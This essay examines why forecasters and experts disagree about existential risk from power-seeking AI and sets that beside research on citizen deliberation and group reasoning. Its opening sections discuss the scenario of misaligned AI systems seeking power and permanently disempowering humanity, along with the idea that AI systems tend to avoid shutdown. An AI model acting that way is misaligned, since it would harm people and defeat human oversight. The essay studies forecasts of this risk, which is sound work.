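A written argument gives readers more time, and if its steps are numbered, they can say exactly which one they reject. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the case for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Readers assign each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and then multiply the six probabilities. Carlsmith's own estimate was 5%.

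Twelve reviewers gave totals from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), and the middle two were 2% and 3.5%. The highest odds were about 17 million times the lowest, compared with a factor of 333 between the medians in the follow-up study. There is no record of what the reviewers would have said before reading the report, so these numbers don't show whether it changed anyone's mind, but they do show where the reviewers disagreed. Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose total was 65%, gave almost the same chance that the relevant kind of AI would be feasible by 2070 (75% and 77%). But Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance that preventing such systems from seeking power in unintended ways would make them much harder to build, while Kokotajlo gave 75%.

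Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked its superforecasters to assess the same premises. They answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results.

| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
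| Advanced AI that can plan strategically is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligning it is much harder than building a tempting but misaligned version | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
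| All six, estimated as a whole | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their probabilities for the first three multiply to 42%, against Carlsmith's 21%, and those for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against 25%. They expected powerful AI that is hard to align, but they also expected people to contain the damage. Persuading them that alignment is difficult would therefore have changed little, since even certainty on that point would raise the product of all six probabilities by a factor of only 1.7. The sixth premise is partly a question of ethics, as Carlsmith points out, so better forecasting can't settle it.

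The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole was 1%. The product of medians need not equal the median of the products, so this gap could come from combining many people's answers. That can't explain the gap in Kokotajlo's individual estimates, where the six premises multiply to 44% but the stated overall figure was 65%. Kokotajlo suspected that multiplying many stages biases the answer downward. People whose overall estimate doesn't depend entirely on its steps can lose an argument about one step without changing that estimate.

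Carlsmith lowered the 5% estimate only somewhat, because the written reviews had not been very persuasive and Carlsmith had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers. The second reason partly justifies the small change, since evidence that someone fully expects can't move them much. Suppose that Carlsmith, at 5%, was 80% confident that the superforecasters would give lower numbers, and would have gone up to 9% if they had given higher ones. To be consistent, Carlsmith would then have to drop to 4% on seeing the lower numbers, since 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%. By the same reasoning, people who have known for years that others disagree with them will barely move when they hear it again.

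### When the first AI forecasts came due

Nobody can yet check whether the superforecasters were right to expect containment, but some of their forecasts of AI progress can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament's first resolved questions in September 2025 and found that the experts had forecast more accurately than the superforecasters on each of the four tests of AI ability.

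| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts had assigned each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65. But all four resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they are much weaker evidence than that. They are also evidence about how fast AI improves, and only indirectly about what it will do to people.

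The experts may have been closer partly because they expected faster change in general, but this made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups were also too optimistic about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts by almost twice as much.

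Forecasters' accuracy across all the resolved questions was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk, perhaps because the score combines AI with subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons. The questions also favored people who expected little to happen. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of who is right about a break with the past several decades from now. The test also can't show whether the misses changed anyone's mind, because it scores old forecasts without collecting new ones.

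### A panel that answers the same question twice

The institute has since begun asking the same people some questions more than once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The survey doesn't include debate among panelists, so it shows how estimates change without organized deliberation.

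The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who estimated, in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They used the writer Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

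| Average expected impact by 2040 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The gap between the panel's groups halved in nine months. Eight weeks of argument about existential catastrophe had closed only a fifth of another gap when measured in percentage points, and less in log-odds. The two results concern different questions and scales, but the panel shows that groups can converge without an organized discussion.

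Advances in AI between the two surveys are a plausible cause of the change in estimates, but the panel has no comparison group that missed the news. Superforecasters could also have moved toward the experts' published answers after reading them, or talked to colleagues who had changed their minds. Individual answers were also unstable. While 15% of participants went up by more than one point, 11% went down by more than one, so the averages hide a lot of movement in both directions. If the news clearly called for higher estimates, the decreases need another explanation.

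People can expect AI to have a larger impact without worrying more about it. Superforecasters raised their expectations the most, but in the same survey 70% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

Superforecasters and experts gave similar dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human ability across most kinds of work. The question required a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Both groups gave a median 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. Because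 these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, a forecaster who held both of the experts' medians would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, which is half of 80%.

Both groups may still be underestimating AI progress. When the survey opened on April 20, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert about 1.5 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. Panelists' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

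### Catastrophe forecasts in June 2026

The next survey (May 19 to June 10, 2026) asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, with the same death toll as in the tournament's definition. These are the expert medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
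| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk at 12% by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. The new figures are lower even for the rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The drop may reflect a change in who answered, since the new panel includes many economists and policy researchers, while many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism. Only questions put to the same people twice are much help in showing whether anyone changed their mind.

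The scenarios show how much the experts expect events to matter. The median expert's odds of catastrophe by 2100 are about 5.4 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, whereas eight weeks of argument multiplied the median skeptic's odds by 1.2. But both scenarios are imagined, and people who say an event would change their estimate may find reasons not to change it when the event happens.

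The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. In 2022, superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity. The two results are compatible if superforecasters expect accidents but doubt that they will escalate, which is also how they answered Carlsmith's premises. In their written reasons, panelists disagreed about whether accidents would escalate. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill 10% of the world's population.

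The tenth survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered the benefits of AI. Its forecasts include a ten-year rise in life expectancy if progress is rapid. A panelist impressed by fast progress could therefore become both more hopeful and more worried.

### People who say what changed their minds

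People who announce a change of mind can explain their reasons, which a panel average doesn't show. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In an earlier conversation with the Limitless Podcast, Patel had put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%.

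In 2025, Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that the models were now close, citing their results in forecasting competitions and their solutions to open problems in mathematics.

Both writers changed their views about what AI can do, a subject on which results arrive within months and are hard to explain away. Neither case shows that the same results would change an estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100. The two writers are also a biased sample, since people whose views stay the same seldom publish an essay about it. People may also be wrong about why they changed their minds, especially if their friends and colleagues were changing theirs at the same time.

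### What the disagreement is about

One explanation for the disagreement is that skeptical experts don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to act as agents with drives of their own. The survey also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. About 63% of the experts had never heard of the concept or knew only its name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks.

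Field suggests that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief, and worry could equally lead people to read the literature. In a more direct test, Field had participants rate nine statements about AI, read one of four short passages and rate the statements again. Three passages warned about technology, and the fourth was an AI news story that didn't discuss existential risk. No passage clearly changed people's views. The test could have missed a modest effect, because it split 87 people among four passages and involved less than five minutes of reading. The result doesn't contradict the changes of view among newcomers at Harvard, who had chosen to come and had an hour of argument.

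Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break statements by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, including some the speakers left unstated. The models then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker and identified the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were resolved. On average, 40.1% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% current facts and 11.1% values. Speakers cited current facts far more often than they disputed each other's. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but most of the paired speakers never spoke to each other and might have resolved some of their differences if they had.

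Economic forecasts show a similar pattern. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast it would arrive. Events can settle the question of pace within a few years, but experts may still disagree about the economic effects after the technology arrives.

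Koçak and colleagues hope that research and critical tests can narrow causal disagreements. This can probably work for many of them, but one of their own examples would be hard to settle this way. LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answers that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. Both can accept the whole historical record, because humanity survived every case in it.

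## Experiments in which citizens deliberate on public questions

Arguments about AI risk tend to stall on questions that nobody can test soon. Political scientists have run experiments in which citizens discuss other long-running disagreements, about immigration, taxes and climate policy, at length and under good conditions. These discussions change far more minds than the forecasters' did, but the researchers measured opinions about policy, not estimates of probability.

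### How a Deliberative Poll works

The best-known format is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the procedure. The organizers first survey a random sample of the public, as in any opinion poll. They then invite members of the sample to spend a weekend together and send them a balanced briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. During the weekend, participants talk in small groups, each with a trained moderator. The groups also write questions and put them to experts and politicians who disagree with one another.

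At the end, everyone answers the original survey again, in private. Where possible, a control group answers the survey both times without attending the deliberation or reading the briefing. The eight-week study of AI forecasters had no control group.

Participants in a Deliberative Poll don't have to reach a joint decision. There is no show of hands, and moderators encourage participants to discuss the arguments on both sides without saying which side they favor. Citizens' juries usually consist of a couple of dozen people who try to agree on recommendations.

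### America in One Room

The most striking results come from America in One Room, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three finished. Another 844 voters were the control group. Participants discussed 47 proposals in groups of about 13 and rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

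On 26 of the proposals, the two parties began on opposite sides. At least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other, and most other members of each party leaned toward their party's end. These are the average ratings for five of the 26.

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
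| Accept fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |

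When the parties converged, one usually moved more than the other. On immigration, most of the convergence came from Republicans, while Democrats became slightly more liberal. On the minimum wage and the savings bond, most of it came from Democrats, who worried about the national debt and about imposing one wage on places with very different economies. The gap grew on a few proposals, including a Green New Deal, where it went from 4.6 to 5.0 points. The control group hardly changed. Compared with that group, the parties moved significantly closer, or ended up on the same side, on 20 of the 26 proposals.

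Averaged over all 26 proposals, the gap between the parties fell from 3.9 points to 3.0, or by 23%. That is about the same as the 20% reduction in the gap between the skeptics and the concerned forecasters, measured in percentage points, although the citizens' deliberation is a famous success and the forecasters' an apparent failure.

America in One Room looks much more successful partly because people usually describe its results by counting supporters. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying for legal status fell from 79% to 40%, although the average Republican rating fell only from 7.9 to 5.3. Many people were close enough to the midpoint that a moderate change moved them to or past it, whereas the median AI skeptic was far from any such threshold.

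The two results also differ. The control group makes it likely that the weekend caused most of the 23%, whereas news may explain some of the forecasters' convergence. The forecasters' gap also shrank much less when measured in log-odds, a scale with no equivalent for ratings from 0 to 10. In Dallas, each party moved a lot on some proposals, while the median skeptic hardly moved.

Participants who began at 0 or 10 converged on all 26 proposals. Part of this was inevitable, because someone at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inward. But their convergence was still significant on all 26 when Fishkin and colleagues compared them with people in the control group who also began at 0 or 10.

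### Why partisans moved

Fishkin and colleagues think that partisans had formed their opinions from one-sided arguments, without seriously considering the other side's case. During the weekend, they heard arguments that were new to them and had a reason to weigh them fairly, because they had to explain their thinking to people who disagreed.

Some of the evidence fits this account. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that started out less polarized, though they may also have had less of a gap to close. In earlier Deliberative Polls that tested the briefing separately, people who received information without discussing it changed their opinions little or not at all. Having a good counterargument available may therefore matter less than facing someone who believes it and expects a reply.

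If this is right, the same treatment should do much less for people who already know the other side's case. The Harvard audience showed this pattern, as newcomers to AI risk changed their views and experts did not. The hypothesis would also help explain why the AI forecasters still disagreed even though they could summarize each other's arguments well, since people who can state an argument accurately have usually already decided how much weight to give it.

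The weekend also changed how partisans felt about each other. On a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Ratings in the control group barely changed. People can therefore come to like their opponents better while still disagreeing with them on most questions, and a study that measured only opinions would miss that change.

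### Ten months later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people again in July 2020. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Participants' average score | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
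| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

More than two thirds of the shift on immigration and more than four fifths of the shifts on foreign policy and the economy had disappeared. Health care was an exception, but its initial shift had been small. Once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group, there seemed to be no lasting effects on policy opinions.

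Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues reply that a public consultation needs to measure what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds, and that it matters little if they later forget them. This is a fair defense of the Deliberative Poll as a way to advise a government, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hopes that deliberation will settle a dispute, because the participants went back to their usual friends and news sources and mostly returned to their earlier opinions.

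The event had almost no lasting effect on the participants' opinions, but it changed their behavior for longer. According to CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from a Stanford research center, the control group favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by about four points shortly before the 2020 election, while the participants favored Biden by 28. The participants were also more likely to intend to vote, to follow the campaign and to think their political opinions were worth hearing. The researchers attribute this to an interest in politics that the weekend awakened and that then kept growing by itself.

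### When everyone in the room agrees

Discussion can also push groups with opposing views further apart. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

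Group polarization is the tendency of a group to move further in the direction it already leaned. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who did most to publicize it, offers two explanations. People in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favor. They also compare themselves with the others and adjust their views to fit in.

The first of these can start without any irrationality. If a Boulder resident hears three good new arguments for a climate treaty, each may deserve some weight. The mistake is to forget that a room full of liberals would have produced three such arguments whether or not the treaty was a good idea. A listener who allowed for this would treat the arguments as weaker evidence, with likelihood ratios closer to 1.

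Deliberative Polls show little group polarization. Sunstein (2000) accepted this even before the Colorado experiment and attributed it to the polls' distinctive setting. Data from 21 of these polls, most of them in Britain and the United States, cover 372 small groups and 139 policy issues, or 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. The group's average opinion moved toward the nearer extreme in only 45% of these pairs. Groups moved toward the initial views of their more privileged members, whether men, the better educated or the better off, slightly less than half the time.

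More surprisingly, the groups barely converged. Opinions within a group became more alike in about 60% of the combinations, but typically by very little. In a group of 20, two people moving a tenth of the scale toward the average would produce a slightly larger effect. Yet the typical participant's answer changed by a fifth of the scale. Some of that must be noise, since people's survey answers vary even without a discussion, but opinions clearly moved a lot, in different directions. A discussion can change many individual opinions and leave a group about as divided as before. The strong convergence in Dallas was between political parties, on proposals that the researchers had chosen because the parties were so divided on them.

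The most obvious difference between the Colorado groups and Deliberative Polls is their membership. Deliberative Polls assign people to groups at random, which brings together people with different opinions, and the briefing supplies arguments for both sides even if nobody in the group would have thought of them. Participants answer surveys privately and don't have to reach a group decision, which reduces the pressure to conform. Moderators matter too, and in Dallas more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that theirs had tried to influence the group. Because Deliberative Polls combine all these features, comparing them with the Colorado groups can't show which ones have the most effect.

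The 2022 forecasting tournament lacked some of these protections, since superforecasters and experts first met in separate groups, as the people of Boulder and Colorado Springs did. But the eight-week study had mixed, moderated discussions, and participants' estimates still changed little. Good design can probably keep a discussion from making people's views more extreme, but it isn't enough to make those views converge.

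### Agreeing on the question but not the answer

Deliberation may help a group even if its members never agree. Suppose three voters must decide whether their country should accept fewer refugees, the same number or more.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fewer | Same | More |
| Ben | Same | More | Fewer |
| Cara | More | Fewer | Same |

Ana and Cara prefer "fewer" to "same", Ana and Ben prefer "same" to "more", and Ben and Cara prefer "more" to "fewer". The majority's preferences therefore form a circle, and whichever option the group chooses, two of the three voters would rather have a different one.

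The circle arises because Cara ranks the middle option, "same", last. Perhaps she thinks the present program is badly run and would rather expand it properly or cut it back. Suppose discussion persuades her that the question is really about how many refugees to accept. She still wants more, but now prefers "same" to "fewer". "Same" then beats both alternatives, and the circle disappears, although no voter's first choice has changed.

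Their preferences are now single-peaked. This means the options can be put in one order, here from fewer to more, so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favorite in either direction. Political theorists call agreement on such an order a meta-agreement, in which people agree on what the question is about but not on the answer. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favorite will then beat every other option.

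List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using data from Deliberative Polls. After deliberation, participants' rankings came closer to being single-peaked. The change was larger on issues that had received less public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. They also found that the change was not just a by-product of people agreeing more about the answer.

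But the improvement need not come from meta-agreement. Ottonelli and Porello (2013), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that the conditions for it are very demanding and leave little room for pluralism. Someone who sees refugee policy as a question of numbers and someone who sees it as a question of legal duty may both have good reasons, and it isn't obvious that either should give up their view. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) reports computer simulations in which rational deliberation tended to produce single-plateaued preferences, where several adjacent options can tie as a person's favorite. The paper argues that the meta-agreement explanation doesn't extend to such preferences.

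Estimates of AI risk meet the strict version of meta-agreement almost automatically. Probabilities already lie in order on a line, and someone whose estimate is 5% will presumably think 6% a better answer than 20%. Majority preferences among the estimates therefore don't form a cycle, and a group can always take the median, but doing so doesn't bring anyone's estimate closer to anyone else's.

In a looser sense, the forecasters partly reached a meta-agreement, since they accepted a common definition of the catastrophe. But they disagreed about which base rates apply to AI, which is close to disagreeing about what the question is. Even with a complete meta-agreement, each side could have kept its risk estimate.

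### An AI mediator

AI can take over some of the work of running these discussions. Fishkin and colleagues describe an online platform where an automated moderator runs small groups by video, so that far more people can take part. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) used the Habermas Machine, an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to write statements that a divided group could endorse.

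Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks a winner by a simulated vote. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer and less biased. The human mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator. Participants' views tended to converge after the process.

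The system is designed to produce statements that people endorse. A statement might win support because it identifies a view that everyone can share on reflection, or because it is vague about whatever divides them. For example, both the skeptics and the concerned forecasters would probably accept "AI companies should take serious risks seriously" without changing any of their estimates. On questions of fact, the most acceptable statement may also be false. A mediator that looks for common ground does almost the opposite of a debater, who looks for flaws in the other side's answer.

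### Opinions about policy and estimates of risk

Citizens have also deliberated about AI. In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum for Meta with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed how chatbots should behave, and most concluded that chatbots should be allowed to act like humans as long as users know they are talking to a machine. This question was about which rules people want, so two people could agree on the answer even if one put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and the other at 25%.

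Opinions about policy depend on values as well as facts. A Republican in Dallas who heard someone describe an undocumented relative might have learned a fact about the immigration system, or might have come to care more about people in that position. Either could move a rating from 8 to 5. Only learning the fact should affect an estimate of probability, so deliberation can change an opinion about refugees in more ways than it can change an estimate of extinction risk.

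Most citizens also begin with little information. One vote rarely decides an election, so people reasonably spend their time on other things, which political scientists call rational ignorance. Someone can spend more time thinking about trade policy in a weekend of discussion than in their whole life before it. The AI forecasters had far less to learn about the main arguments.

Researchers can't score the Dallas ratings for accuracy, because there is no correct rating from 0 to 10 for a policy like the minimum wage. Participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy, which suggests that the event didn't consistently favor one party but doesn't show that either move was an improvement. Supporters of deliberation say that it brings people closer to what they would think with unlimited information and time to reflect. That claim is hard to test because nobody has either. Researchers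 can test it more directly by giving groups a problem with a known solution and checking whether the people who change their minds are the ones who were wrong at first.

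## Group discussion when the right answer can be shown

Psychologists have given groups problems of this kind for decades. How much the groups gain from talking depends largely on demonstrability, the degree to which someone who has the correct answer can show the others that it is correct. Laughlin and Ellis set out the conditions for it in 1986. As Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, summarize them, an answer is fully demonstrable if:

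1. the group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for working out the answer;
2. the group has enough information to work it out with that system;
3. at least one member knows the correct answer, and is able and motivated to demonstrate it;
4. the other members can recognize a correct answer when someone presents it.

Few tasks meet all four conditions, so Levine and Smith treat demonstrability as a matter of degree. Algebra problems are near the top of the scale, and jury verdicts are near the bottom.

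### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that meets the conditions well. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"?

| Card | Could the hidden side break the rule? |
|---|---|
| A | Yes, if it is an odd number |
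| K | No, because the rule doesn't mention consonants |
| 4 | No, because a vowel would fit the rule and a consonant is irrelevant to it |
| 7 | Yes, if it is a vowel |

The answer is A and 7. Many people pick A and 4, the cards the rule mentions, and only about 10% solve the puzzle alone, according to *Reasoning as a social competence*. That paper contrasts this with an experiment by Moshman and Geil (1998), in which about three quarters of groups found the answer.

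A member who sees why the 7 must be turned over can ask the others what would happen if there were an A on the back. They can check the answer themselves, without trusting the speaker. But they need to agree on what "if" means. Someone who reads the rule as "if and only if" should turn over all four cards, and arguing about the 7 won't settle that disagreement.

Levine and Smith describe three patterns in how groups reach an answer. On the most demonstrable problems, one member with the right answer is enough, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". On vocabulary and general knowledge, it usually takes two. On matters of judgment, the larger faction tends to win, partly because it has more arguments and more speaking time. Suppose one person in ten can solve a problem alone, and we form groups of five at random. The chance that a group contains at least one solver is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.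 The chance of at least two is 8%, and the chance that solvers are a majority is under 1%. So if most people start out wrong, a group that follows its majority will do worse than one person working alone.

Moshman and Geil's groups did even better than the 41% that "truth wins" would predict for groups of that size, so some of them must have worked out an answer that no member had at the start. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* also points to research finding that the strength of a person's argument, but not their confidence, predicts whether they will win over the majority.

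The gain is smaller when people have opinions about the conclusion. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* describes two experiments with syllogisms about factual matters. In the syllogism "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly," the conclusion is believable but doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. Groups judged such arguments better than individuals did, but the improvement was modest compared with the card puzzle, even though the logic can be checked just as well. People who find human extinction unbelievable, or inevitable, probably face the same difficulty when they assess the steps of an argument about AI.

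### Facts that nobody mentions

A group can have all the information it needs and still fail to use it. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes an experiment in which students met in groups of four to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had the most good qualities, but in one version the researchers divided the facts so that each student got a misleading picture.

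| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 8 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 4 bad |
| What each student read | 2 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 1 bad |

Each student had a different two of A's eight good points, so the group had all of them between its members. The researchers had also warned the students that others in their group might know things they didn't. Groups chose A 83% of the time when every student read the full profiles, but 18% of the time when the facts were divided among them. In the version shown here, discussion raised individual support for B from 61% to 75%.

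Psychologists call this a hidden profile. One cause is that more people can bring up a widely known fact. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Members also tend to mention facts that favor the candidate they already prefer. Once someone mentions a widely known fact, others confirm and repeat it, which makes it seem more trustworthy.

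Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out more information, so in a second version they gave half of each group facts that favored B and the other half facts that favored C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% in the first version, though the difference could be due to chance. Supporters of two wrong answers can argue at length without finding the right one. Across both versions, all seven groups that chose A happened to include at least two members who favored it from the start.

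The best candidate for president is a matter of judgment, even when all the facts are known. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992) describes a test of whether groups do better when they believe a problem has a demonstrable answer. Students read a murder mystery, with the critical clues scattered among the members of each group. The researchers told some groups that they had enough evidence to identify the murderer, and told others that they didn't. Groups told they had enough evidence named the right suspect 67% of the time, compared with 35% for the others, and spent more of their time on the critical clues. Because the researchers varied only what the groups believed about the task, this is better evidence that demonstrability matters than a comparison between algebra and jury verdicts, which differ in many other ways.

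Differences in what participants knew might explain some of the disagreement in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but they are a poor explanation for the disagreement in the eight-week study. Participants in that study knew the other side's arguments well and had plenty of time, and Levine and Smith report that longer discussions reduce the neglect of unshared facts.

### Averaging the answers of small groups

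General-knowledge questions fall between the card puzzle and the choice of a president. Hardly anyone can prove from memory how tall the Eiffel Tower is, but people can give reasons for a guess, such as the height of a typical floor. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a live event eight such questions. Everyone first answered alone. Then they formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

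Averaging many independent guesses is already a good method, but it has a limit. If *n* people guess independently, the expected squared error of their average is:

**bias² + variance ÷ *n***

The variance measures how widely individual guesses scatter, and the bias is the error that people have in common. A bigger crowd reduces only the effect of the variance. With 1,400 people that effect has almost disappeared, so asking more people would help little.

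Discussion reduced the bias. The answers that groups agreed on were closer to the truth, on average, than the mean of their members' first guesses. As a result, the average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first guesses. On questions nobody had discussed, the averages improved by less than 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the gain. In a smaller laboratory version with 100 people, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, and gave much lower ratings to the suggestion that they had averaged their numbers.

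Estimates within each group converged, while the groups' averages spread further apart, as in group polarization. That spread was useful, as the average of five revised estimates, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all the first guesses in the auditorium. It seems best to let people talk in small groups and keep the groups separate until the end. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites this result to support having people who judge a debate discuss it briefly in small groups.

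Navajas and colleagues could measure the bias because they knew the answers. Nobody can yet tell whether superforecasters as a group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 too low, or experts put it too high. If either group is biased, recruiting more superforecasters or experts would not correct the error.

### Forecasting teams, human and artificial

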